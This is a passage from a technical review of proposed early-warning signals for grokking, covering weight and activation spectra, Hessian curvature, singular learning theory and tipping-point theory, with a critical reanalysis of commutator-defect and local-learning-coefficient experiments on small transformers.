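Papers on grokking often discuss the spectrum of the activations alongside the spectrum of the weights, and even use the same names for the statistics. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, run a fixed set of probe inputs through a network and record the activations in the layer just before the output. They compute the covariance matrix of these activations, which describes how the *d* units in the layer vary together over the inputs. If *p*ᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the normalized spectral entropy is

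−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln d.

The normalized entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along a single line. The effective rank of the activations is *e* raised to the entropy before division by ln *d*. In a layer with 128 units, a normalized entropy of 0.6 corresponds to an effective rank of about 18.

The calculation needs no gradients or labels, but its result depends on the inputs used. For example, a layer that copies its input unchanged has equal singular values, so its weight matrix has the highest possible effective rank. If the probe inputs all lie along one line, however, the layer's activations have an effective rank of 1. More varied inputs would raise that number without any change in the weights. The number of inputs also matters. Activations from 50 probes can vary in at most 49 directions, so Truong and colleagues use more probes than the layer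 has units.

The spectra of weights and activations can also change at different times during training. The activations in a late layer depend on all the earlier layers, so their entropy can fall while the spectrum of that layer's own weights stays the same. Truong and colleagues stress that the spectral entropies of weights and activations are not interchangeable, and a lead time measured for one is not evidence about the other.

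## Why spectra and curvature might change before behavior does

A lead time measured in a few runs is easier to believe if some mechanism explains it. Theorists have worked out several mechanisms, mostly for networks far simpler than those used in practice. In some of these theories the weights change well before the loss visibly falls, in others the two change at the same time, and some theories don't predict timing.

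### Singular values that grow along an S-curve

The clearest case for weight statistics changing before behavior comes from deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a network with two weight matrices that has to learn a table linking inputs to outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a table of the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker patterns separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

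If the starting weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern separately. Two numbers then describe its progress on one pattern: the weight *a* that carries the pattern into the hidden layer, and the weight *b* that carries it out again. The loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)², and gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The time constant *τ* is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are small, neither gets anywhere quickly. If they start out equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows *τ* du/dt = 2*u*(*s* − *u*), and the time it takes to grow from *u*₀ to *u* is

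t = (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

This is an S-shaped curve. With a target of 1 and a starting product of 0.001, it gives the following values.

| Time (in time constants) | Product *ab* | Weight in each layer | Fall in loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | none |
| 1.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 2.35 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 19% |
| 3.45 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% |

By 1.16 time constants, the weight in each layer has tripled, while the loss has fallen by only 2 percent. The layers change earlier than their product because each layer's weight is the square root of that product. Weaker patterns take longer to learn. From the same starting value, a pattern with a target of 0.5 needs 6.21 time constants to get halfway to its target. The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones, in a series of separate transitions.

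The delay comes from depth. In a network with a single weight matrix, the strength of the pattern grows as *s*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)). This growth is fastest at the start, so there is no plateau during which a warning could appear.

In the table, the weights also change noticeably before the fall in the loss becomes visible. With one pattern, the loss depends only on *ab*, so a perfectly precise loss curve would give the same warning. The weights have an advantage only when many patterns contribute to one noisy loss, and a 2 percent change in one pattern's share is too small to detect among the others.

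The exact solution requires specially chosen starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that it was also accurate for small random weights. A nonlinear network followed roughly the same curves on one task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. The equations describe only the training error, which in grokking has already fallen when the wait for the test error to fall begins.

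### A new component has to clear the noise

In a real layer, a growing component is at first hidden by the random values left over from initialization. Its strength may triple without visibly changing the singular values of the whole matrix.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the threshold at which such a component becomes visible in noisy data. Suppose there are as many samples as variables, and the data have variance 1 in every direction except one. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the rest only if the variance in that direction exceeds 2. At a variance of 1.9, the largest eigenvalue settles at 4, the same value as if the variance were 1 in every direction. At a variance of 3, it settles at 4.5. They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and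 conjectured the same threshold for real data.

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives the version that fits a weight matrix. Take a large square matrix of random noise, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, and add a single component of strength *k*. If *k* is below 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and its singular vector has no overlap with the component. If *k* is above 1, the largest singular value is *k* + 1/*k* and the squared overlap is 1 − 1/*k*². When *k* is 1.1, the largest singular value is 2.009 and the squared overlap is 17 percent. When *k* is 2, they are 2.5 and 75 percent.

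This shortens the warning from the S-curve. To combine the two results, suppose the noise in a layer hides any component weaker than 0.2. The weight in the table passes 0.2 after 1.86 time constants, when the loss has fallen by 8 percent. If the noise hides everything below 0.5, the component emerges after 2.90 time constants, when the loss has fallen by 44 percent. This estimate is rough because the exact solution assumes that random weights do not interfere, but it suggests that the warning comes earliest in networks that start with small weights.

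The threshold applies only when the component's direction is unknown. A researcher who knew the component's singular vectors could project the matrix onto them and track the component's growth from far earlier, much as Nanda and colleagues tracked their five frequencies.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, put the noise and the training into one solvable model, a linear network with a single layer that learns one component. Each step shrinks the random part and strengthens the learned part. With learning rate *η*, rows-to-columns ratio *r* and initial noise level *σ*, the component separates from the noise after

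t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / ln(1 − η)

steps. At that moment the loss has dropped to 1/(1 + *r*^(1/4)*σ*)² of its starting value, whatever the learning rate. For a square matrix with *σ* = 1 that is a quarter, so the spectrum gives no advance warning at all. With *σ* = 0.1, the loss has fallen by 17 percent. A single-layer model has no plateau, so this is a hard case for an early signal, but it does show that a sharp spectral transition can arrive late.

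An outlying eigenvalue can also be a false alarm. In the same model, too large a learning rate produces outliers unrelated to what the network is learning, and their chance overlap with the true component fades as training continues. Park and colleagues suggest training from several random seeds and comparing the top eigenvectors, which line up across runs only if they reflect a common signal. This check doesn't require knowing the true component. It is easy to run on a small network but takes a great deal of compute on a large one.

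In practice, a singular value also does not always separate from the rest before behavior changes. Xu tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix on a bracket-matching task and on SCAN, which involves translating commands into actions. In both tasks, the gap was still small when the network grokked and kept widening long afterward. Xu concludes that the gap was a consequence of grokking under continued weight decay.

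### A warning at the bottom of the Hessian spectrum

The same kind of separation can occur in the Hessian, where theory shows that it can appear before the network learns the corresponding features. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks whose target depends on a few hidden directions in the input. Gradient descent learns some of these directions within a fixed number of steps, while the weights stay almost perpendicular to the others, called the "hard" directions. But if there are enough training examples per input dimension, the Hessian develops a negative eigenvalue that is separate from the rest, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the hard directions. The loss curves downward along this eigenvector, so the network can later descend along it.

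A rough calculation shows how long the lead could be. Suppose the curvature along the hidden direction is −*h*. Each step multiplies the weights' small component in that direction by 1 + *ηh*. With 5,000 input dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√5000, or 1/71, with the hidden direction. Growing by a factor of 71 takes about 430 steps if *ηh* is 0.01 and about 850 if it is 0.005. This agrees with Montanari and Wang's prediction that the wait lengthens as the amount of data approaches the threshold, where the eigenvalue's gap from the rest shrinks to zero.

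For a single neuron learning to square a hidden coordinate, they predicted a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension, and simulations matched this prediction. In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value, and the network learned the hidden direction later, as in grokking. They proved when the eigenvalue appears, but the claim that it drives the later learning is still a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and these simulations.

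Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, would not show this signal. In the two-weight network from the S-curve, with *a* = *b* and a target of 1, the Hessian has eigenvalue 3*u* − 1 along the direction of growth and 1 − *u* across it. These start at −0.997 and 0.999. The sharpness first falls from about 1 to 0.5. It starts to rise only when the product *u* passes 0.5, with the loss already down 75 percent, and ends at 2. The negative eigenvalue marks the direction of growth throughout the plateau, but it is there from the first step, so its presence alone would not predict when the transition will come.

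### Free energy and the critical sample size

Singular learning theory, the source of the LLC, explains sudden changes differently. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner does not hold a single set of weights. Instead, it spreads probability over all of them and updates it as data arrive. Hoogland and colleagues state the central formula, due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. With *n* examples, the free energy of a region around a solution is approximately

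F = n × loss + LLC × ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes complexity. The error term grows faster with the amount of data, *n*, so the most probable solution can shift from a simple, less accurate one to a more complex, more accurate one as *n* increases.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. It overtakes the simple solution when its advantage in accuracy equals its cost in complexity:

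0.001 × n = 5 × ln n.

The relevant crossing is at about *n* = 54,500, and the switch is abrupt. With 5,000 more examples, the free energies differ by about 4.6, which makes the complex solution about 95 times as probable as the simple one. The formula leaves out smaller terms that can move the crossing. For example, an extra constant of 5 favoring the simple solution would delay the crossing to about 60,000 examples.

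The theory predicts a sharp transition but no early signal in the LLC. Each of the two solutions has its own LLC, which doesn't change as the transition approaches. The LLC of the region holding most of the probability jumps when the probability moves to the other solution, so the jump coincides with the transition. Predicting the transition would require knowing the other solution's loss and LLC in advance.

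Applying this to ordinary training takes a further step, because *n* counts examples, not training steps. Gradient descent follows one set of weights along a path, and it can stay near a solution long after a better one exists if no easy route connects them. One reason to expect some resemblance is that the noise from random batches, under some conditions, makes the weights sample from something like a Bayesian distribution. Hoogland and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) made rapid transitions under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but they call the link to training an analogy. Elliott and colleagues proved a version of the formula for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of the loss, and they describe the link to gradient descent as conjectural.

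In grokking, the dataset stays the same size throughout, and both the memorizing and the generalizing solution fit it almost perfectly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, so the formula favors it when the losses are close. The theory therefore ranks the two solutions, but the optimizer's dynamics determine when the network switches. The LLC also falls at this transition, whereas it rises in the example above, so a detector that checks for change in only one direction would miss one of the two transitions.

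### Why a tail exponent of 2

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based their heavy-tail theory on the observation that the weight matrices of well-trained networks tend to have spectra with long, roughly power-law tails, unlike random matrices with independent, light-tailed entries. They modeled the trained matrices as if their entries came from a heavy-tailed distribution, although they attribute the spectral tails to strong correlations among the weights. They used the tail exponent α to sort layers into stages, from nearly random to strongly structured.

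Some of the special status of α = 2 follows from the mathematics of power laws. If the tail starts at *x*_min, the average eigenvalue in it is

x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2).

The mean of the power-law tail is 2*x*_min when α is 3, 11*x*_min when α is 2.1, and infinite when α is 2. The largest eigenvalue also grows as α falls. Among 100 tail eigenvalues, the largest is typically around 10 times *x*_min if α is 3, 100 times if α is 2, and 10,000 times if α is 1.5. Below 2, a few directions can therefore outweigh everything else in the layer. That makes overfitting plausible, but it does not show that a layer with α = 2 generalizes best.

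SETOL, by Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, tries to supply the missing argument. It treats the trained layer as a teacher and estimates how well random students that resemble it would reproduce its outputs. Using several approximations from statistical physics, it derives a formula for the layer's quality in terms of its spectrum. The derivation assumes that the part of the layer that generalizes lies in the tail, and that the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1, as 4, 1 and 1/4 do. In trained networks, Martin and Hinrichs observe that the cut-off that satisfies this condition and the cut-off from the power-law fit nearly coincide when α is near 2. This agreement is an empirical finding and not part of the derivation, as the theory's full name, "semi-empirical theory of learning", reflects.

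Neither version of the theory has an equation for how α changes during training. A fall toward 2 should accompany learning, and a fall below 2 should accompany overfitting, but the theory doesn't predict that either will happen before test accuracy changes. Heavy tails can also result from a learning rate that is too large for the network to learn properly, as in the model of Park and colleagues, where the spectrum eventually becomes a power law.

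### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

According to Kalra and colleagues, sharpness often drops early in training and then climbs steadily, a rise researchers call progressive sharpening. At a constant learning rate *η*, it climbs until it reaches about 2/*η*, the stability limit for plain gradient descent. Training does not usually diverge there, because the overshooting pushes the weights toward regions of lower curvature. The sharpness then hovers around the limit while the loss keeps falling, in a regime called the edge of stability.

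Once a network reaches the edge of stability, its sharpness depends mostly on the optimizer's settings. It stays near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and climbs toward 400 at 0.005. Weight decay slightly lowers the limit on sharpness. With Adam, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness and is higher by a factor that depends on the momentum setting. This factor is 19 at the common momentum value of 0.9.

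Most large runs also change the learning rate on a schedule, raising it at the start and lowering it at the end. Kalra and colleagues found that, in small language models, the preconditioned sharpness fell during the warm-up, stayed level while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell. An alarm for rising sharpness would therefore go off whenever an engineer lowered the learning rate. If the model happened to gain an ability at the same time, the alarm could be mistaken for a successful prediction.

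Sharpness is more informative before it reaches the limit, because the optimizer does not yet hold it there. After that, the other eigenvalues may be more informative. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that uses the whole Hessian spectrum. At the edge of stability, small differences between two copies of the weights grow in some directions and shrink in others, and the measure estimates the dimension of the set in which the weights keep moving. The paper proves a bound on the gap between training and test loss that depends on this dimension. The bound concerns the region where training settles in the long run, so it is little help in predicting a transition still to come.

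### Tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have their own theory of early warnings. A lake or fish population in a stable state recovers from small disturbances. As it approaches a tipping point, where that state disappears, it recovers more slowly, and the effects of successive disturbances accumulate.

In the simplest model, a quantity keeps a fraction *ρ* of its displacement at each step and receives a random push of variance *v*. Its long-run variance is *v*/(1 − *ρ*²), which is 1.3*v* when *ρ* is 0.5, 5.3*v* when it is 0.9, and 50*v* when it is 0.99. The warning signs are therefore rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each value resembles the previous one more closely.

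Near a minimum, a gradient step along a direction with curvature *h* leaves a fraction 1 − *ηh* of the displacement. If the minimum is about to vanish, *h* approaches zero in some direction and recovery slows, as the theory predicts. But variance also rises at the edge of stability. The fraction is 0.9 when *ηh* = 0.1 and −0.9 when *ηh* = 1.9, and in both cases the variance of the weights is 5.3 times that of the noise added at each step. The autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because it is positive in the first and negative in the second, where the weights jump across the valley at every step.

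The theory also requires a stable state that loses its stability, which many training plateaus lack. In the two-weight network, the point *a* = *b* = 0 is unstable from the beginning, and the network is slow to leave the area only because the slope there is tiny. In the free-energy account, the probability can move to another solution without the old one weakening first.

Even in ecology, the warning signs have misled researchers who studied only known collapses. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were nowhere near a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. In the runs that collapsed, common warning statistics rose too often beforehand. A population that collapses by chance must first drift unusually far toward the danger zone, and that drift looks like slowing recovery. Studying only networks that grokked could lead to the same mistake. Ecologists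 often have just one lake to study, but researchers can train hundreds of copies of a small network and test the warning statistics on all of them, including those that never grok.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected to any argument from sharpness on the grounds that two networks can behave identically yet differ in sharpness by almost any factor. In the two-weight network, multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *b* by 10 leaves the product *ab* unchanged, so every output stays the same. But the sharpness at a solution with *ab* = 1 is *a*² + *b*², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1. The same rescaling works in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its output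 weights by that number cancels the change. Citing this and later work, Tuci and colleagues conclude that low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

Weight spectra can also change without any change in behavior, and this includes statistics that stay the same when a whole matrix is rescaled. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and its input weight matrix has singular values (1, 1). If one unit's input weights are multiplied by 10 and its output weights are divided by 10, the network behaves the same, but the singular values become (10, 1). The condition number rises from 1 to 10, and the stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01.

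One reply is to use the LLC, which rescaling cannot change, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* emphasizes. The LLC is 1/2 at both solutions of the two-weight network. Rescaling can still change the *estimate*, because the sampler's pull toward the starting point depends on ordinary distance between weights. With the strong pull from the earlier hand calculation (*γ* = 2*nβ*), the estimate is about 0.25 at the balanced solution and 0.49 at the rescaled one.

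A second reply is that training does not rescale weights arbitrarily. Saxe and colleagues show that gradient descent with very small steps keeps *a*² − *b*² constant in the two-weight network. If both weights start at 0.03, both end at 1, and training cannot reach 10 and 0.1. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to comparing the sharpness of two separately trained models than to tracking one model's sharpness during a single run.

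Most grokking experiments use weight decay, which weakens this second reply because it makes *a*² − *b*² shrink exponentially toward zero. A network that reached the unbalanced solution early would move toward the balanced one, and its sharpness would fall from 100 to about 2 with almost no change in what it computes. In a ReLU network, a researcher can test for this by rescaling each unit at every checkpoint so that its input and output weights have equal norms, and measuring the sharpness again. If the drop disappears, it came from the change in balance between the weights.

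## Small-task experiments on curvature before grokking

Theory does not settle whether curvature changes before a network generalizes or at the same time. Much of the experimental evidence concerns the commutator defect, which is large when the outcome of two training steps depends on their order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured it while small transformers learned six operations modulo 97, such as *a* + *b* and *a*² + *b*². In a second paper, Xu repeated the measurements on SCAN, the command-translation task, and on the Dyck task, in which a network reads a string of 24 brackets and reports how many are open at each position.

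| Task | Weights in the network | Training examples | Runs that grokked | Grokking runs with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 4,704 | 72 | 43 |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 2,048 | 12 | 11 |
| Dyck | 150,000 | 50 | 15 | 14 or 15 |

The figure of 72 is an inference. Xu tried six learning rates with three seeds each, and four of the six operations grokked at every rate, which gives 6 × 3 × 4 = 72.

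### The alarm and its lead time

Xu places the onset at the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. In modular arithmetic, the grokking step is the first step where test accuracy reaches 90 percent. In SCAN and Dyck, accuracy has to stay at 98 percent or more for three evaluations in a row.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the models grokked the four operations after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. The onset preceded grokking in all 12 runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average). The next table gives the average lead at each learning rate as a share of the time to grokking.

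| Learning rate | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | – | 97% | – |
| 0.00003 | 95% | – | 96% |
| 0.00005 | – | 90% | – |
| 0.0001 | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| 0.0003 | 88% | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 66% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 43% | 53% | 95% |
| 0.003 | 24% | – | 46% |
| 0.01 | – | – | 92% |

In modular arithmetic at the slowest rate, 95 percent is about 128,000 steps. At the fastest rate, the networks grokked after about 200 steps, and Xu describes the onset as concurrent with grokking.

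The long leads on Dyck depend heavily on the definition of grokking. With a learning rate of 0.001, the three Dyck runs have leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. In a separate analysis of the same seeds, Xu dates grokking to the first step with 95 percent accuracy, which shortens the leads to 400, 1,200 and 800 steps. The third network reached 95 percent at step 1,000 but did not hold 98 percent until step 7,500, so most of its 7,300-step lead came after it had largely generalized. On SCAN, the same change of definition reduces the average lead from about 5,800 steps to about 2,000.

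The onset came at step 200 in all three of those Dyck runs. Xu measured the defect every 100 steps, so the onset was detected at the second or third measurement, while the baseline was still being set. Detection that early is enough to guarantee a long lead.

### The law relating lead time to grokking time

Xu fitted a power law to each task,

lead time = *C* × (grokking time)^*k*,

and found exponents *k* of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. An exponent above 1 means that the lead grows faster than the grokking time. Xu concludes that the warning is most useful when training is slow and waiting is expensive.

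But lead time is the grokking time minus the onset time, so it rises with grokking time even if the onset is unrelated to when the run groks. For example, if the onset were always at step 1,000, runs that grok at steps 2,000 and 100,000 would have lead times of 1,000 and 99,000 steps. Lead time would then scale as grokking time to the power ln 99 / ln 50 ≈ 1.17. Replacing every onset in the published SCAN results with step 1,000, while keeping the 11 actual grokking times, gives an exponent of 1.21, slightly higher than the one from the actual onsets. The SCAN exponent is therefore not evidence that the defect predicts grokking.

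The law also fails within the range of the data. For SCAN, the fitted lead is 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. Any exponent above 1 eventually gives a lead longer than the grokking time.

On Dyck, the exponent exceeds 1 only because of a single run, which grokked at step 1,200 with a lead of 200 steps. Without that run, the exponent drops to 0.97. Xu reports 14 runs with both grokking and an onset in the text, but the table of individual runs lists 15. A fit to all 15 reproduces the published exponent and quality of fit, so the 14 looks like a miscount.

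The delay between onset and grokking varied widely, so the onset gives someone monitoring a run little help in predicting when it will grok. The three Dyck runs with an onset at step 200 grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate and the same onset, step 1,500, grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Among the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the one with the earliest onset (step 1,000) grokked last, and the one with the latest onset (step 13,500) grokked first.

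The lead also depends on weight decay. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together. With a weight decay of 1.0, the networks grokked after about 13,100 steps, and the average lead was 6,533 steps. With 0.5, they grokked after about 16,200 steps, but the lead was only 800 steps, or 5 percent of the time to grokking. The lead grew again with weaker weight decay, reaching 70 percent of the time to grokking at 0.1. An operator who calibrated the alarm on one of these settings would badly misjudge the time left in another.

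In networks that learned three operations at once, the onset preceded grokking in all 27 cases, and Xu reports a probability of 2^−27 that this happened by chance. The 27 cases come from only nine networks, each with one defect curve and three tasks, so 2^−9, or about 0.002, is more defensible. The test rules out only the possibility that the onset is equally likely to precede or follow grokking. Any quantity that changes while the network memorizes its training data would also pass it.

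### Missed transitions and false alarms

The rule missed many transitions in modular arithmetic. It detected an onset in 43 of 72 runs, a hit rate of 60 percent if all 72 grokked. The misses probably occurred mostly at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, against a fixed threshold of 20. On SCAN, one network grokked at step 2,500 without an onset. The onset as the rule defines it is therefore not necessary for grokking, although Xu calls it a necessary condition.

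False alarms are a more serious problem. Two of the six operations, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, never grokked, even with weight decay and up to 200,000 training steps. Their test accuracy never passed 78 percent, yet their defect grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline, past the tenfold mark. The threshold of 20 would have prevented a false alarm only if the baseline was below about 0.7 for a 30-fold rise or 0.4 for a 50-fold rise. Xu concludes that an onset is not sufficient for grokking, which implies that the rule flagged runs like these.

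Total growth separates the two groups, with the operations that grokked reaching at least 513 times their baseline and the others at most 47 times. But this difference appears only in hindsight, because the curves overlap when a warning would be useful. Raising the threshold to 100 times the baseline would remove these false alarms but also shorten the lead, by an amount Xu doesn't report.

Networks trained without weight decay are a second set of controls. In modular arithmetic, the four operations that normally grok showed a comparable acceleration of the defect without weight decay but did not generalize. In the two-operation networks without weight decay, the final defect ranged from 0 to 52, so at least one ended above the threshold of 20. The SCAN and Dyck paper reports zero false positives among six controls without weight decay, but Xu means that none of the six grokked, which does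 not show whether any of them triggered the alarm.

The fairest controls would be runs that failed to grok under the same settings as the runs that grokked. There was one such run on SCAN and one on Dyck, but Xu lists no onset result for either. Even with those results, two runs would be far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

With weight decay of 0.3 or less, the multi-task networks produced another kind of doubtful alarm. Their defect jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline, fell back, and jumped again, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. The onset rule treats the first jump as the onset. A rule that required a lasting rise would ignore these spikes but lose most of the lead time before grokking.

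Measuring the Hessian directly separates the groups no better. Montanari and Wang's theory links a negative eigenvalue to features that a network has not yet learned, and Xu tracked the most negative eigenvalue in the two-operation networks. It averaged −63 with a weight decay of 1.0, −36 with 0.5 and −17 with 0.1, and all of these networks grokked. The networks without weight decay never grokked, yet their average was −50, more negative than with a weight decay of 0.5 or 0.1.

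The end of memorization could explain both the early onsets and the false alarms, since shrinking gradients alone can raise the defect. The baseline is measured at the start of training, when errors and gradients are usually large. This explanation would be easy to check because Xu's training code already computes the gradient norm at every step in order to limit it.

### What the interventions change

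Xu's explanation is that the weights travel along a narrow channel while curvature builds up in the directions perpendicular to it, until the weights escape to the generalizing solution. Xu locates the channel using the few directions in which the weights moved most during an earlier run, here called the learned subspace. The gap between the end points reached by taking the two steps in opposite orders is almost perpendicular to this subspace.

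Nearly any vector would lie mostly outside the learned subspace, because the subspace has about 24 dimensions and the network has 290,000 parameters. Xu therefore compared the learned subspace with random subspaces of the same size and found that it captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the defect. This overlap is greater than chance would predict and fits poorly with the claim that the curvature is perpendicular to the learned directions.

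Xu also intervened in training, either by damping the part of each gradient outside the learned subspace or by pushing the weights in ways meant to increase the defect.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,200 steps (addition) | 9,500–17,500 steps | about 2,900 steps |
| Damping outside the subspace | 20–25% later at strength 0.75; no grokking at full strength | 28,500 steps | 4,500 steps |
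| Added noise | no effect | 8,500 steps | about 40% faster |
| Push along the defect | no effect | no grokking within the budget | 1,500 steps |

The clearest result is on modular arithmetic, where stronger damping delayed grokking more on all four operations, and none of the 12 runs at full strength grokked. However, full strength confines the network to 16 directions, and confining it to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. At intermediate strengths, damping relative to a random subspace changed the grokking time by fewer than 50 steps, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned directions are special.

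This control is weaker than it looks. A random subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so damping everything outside it shrinks nearly the whole gradient evenly. Xu trained with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it largely cancels an even shrinkage. Damping outside the learned subspace changes the gradient's direction, which AdamW does not undo. A better control would change the direction by the same amount without using the learned subspace.

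The damping experiments show that grokking requires updates outside the learned subspace, but not that it requires high curvature, because damping removes part of the update without changing the loss landscape. Pushing along the defect is a more direct test. In modular arithmetic, Xu applied pushes of 50 to 500 times the normal step size every 50 steps, and all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time.

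On SCAN and Dyck, the differences are hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. Damping delayed grokking on Dyck to step 4,500, but runs without intervention at the same learning rate took between 2,900 and 7,500 steps. The SCAN baselines took 9,500 to 17,500 steps, but three runs with the same learning rate in the main experiment took only 6,500 to 7,200. The run that noise supposedly accelerated took 8,500 steps, longer than all three. Xu describes it as about 32 percent faster than the fastest baseline, but that baseline took 9,500 steps, so the run was 11 percent faster.

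The push on Dyck is more suggestive, since 1,500 steps is well below the range of the untouched runs at that learning rate. Noise also sped up grokking on Dyck, so any disturbance might help the network leave a poor solution. Pushes of the same size in random directions, which Xu used in modular arithmetic, would test this.

The multi-task experiments on damping used a single seed. In the two-operation network, removing 7 percent of the gradient outside the subspace tripled the time to grokking, and removing 10 to 25 percent prevented it within 50,000 steps. With 50 percent removed, however, the network did grok, at about step 36,900. Xu suggests that the heavier damping opened a second route to generalization, but with only one run per setting, the result could be due to chance. In the three-operation network, addition grokked at step 25,600 in this experiment's undamped run and at step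 30,500 in the main experiment, even though both used the same seed and weight decay.

### The local learning coefficient during grokking

The LLC should fall at grokking if the generalizing solution is more degenerate than the memorizing one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tests this on addition modulo 53, using a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC peaked after the network had memorized the training data, then fell as validation accuracy rose.

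The LLC peaked before accuracy jumped, but a peak is recognizable only after the curve has been falling for a while, and by then validation accuracy is already rising. The LLC curve also closely resembled the validation loss curve. Unlike validation loss, the LLC needs only training data, so it would be most useful where no suitable validation set exists.

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is a simpler curvature measure that did about as well as the LLC. It stayed closely aligned with the LLC until the end of the transition and also peaked before it. The paper estimated the trace from Hessian-vector products with 100 random vectors, which avoids the long sampling chains used to estimate the LLC.

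The same paper derives formulas for the LLC, and they complicate the explanation. With *K* hidden units and arithmetic modulo *p*, the predicted value for the generalizing solution is

½*K*(3*p* − 1),

which is 80,896 for this network. The formula for the memorizing solution gives at most ½*pK*, or 27,136, so the formulas rank the two solutions in the opposite order from the one the theory needs. They are not directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only variations in the second. The generalizing value would also be lower if the trained network effectively used only some of its units, and it would drop below 27,136 with fewer than about 344 of the 1,024. Experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to *p* and to *K*. The fall during grokking is therefore an observation that these formulas don't yet explain.

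Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the LLC helps explain how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. In chemistry, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy difference. Lakkapragada applied this rule to grokking, using the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network as the energy difference. The relationship had a consistent slope but explained little of the variation in grokking time.

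In a second experiment, on 60 tiny networks that go through several transitions, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. Neither experiment could have forecast a transition, because calculating the change in free energy requires the LLC measured after the transition. The study also computed LLCs only for the 168 networks that grokked. Computing them for the other 332 would have been a good test of how often the LLC falls without generalization following.

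### Does grokking need flatness?

If a network could generalize only at a flat solution, a sharp solution would at least show that it hadn't grokked yet. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested whether generalization requires flatness. They used relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss in the final layer's weights with the size of those weights. Lower values mean a flatter solution. Rescaling individual units doesn't change the measure, so it avoids much of Dinh and colleagues' objection.

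One study trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with three seeds. The relative flatness measure stayed high throughout memorization and dropped sharply near the point where generalization began, "never before" it, so the drop coincided with generalization and gave no early warning. Another candidate signal, the tight clustering of activations from the same class, had already begun during memorization.

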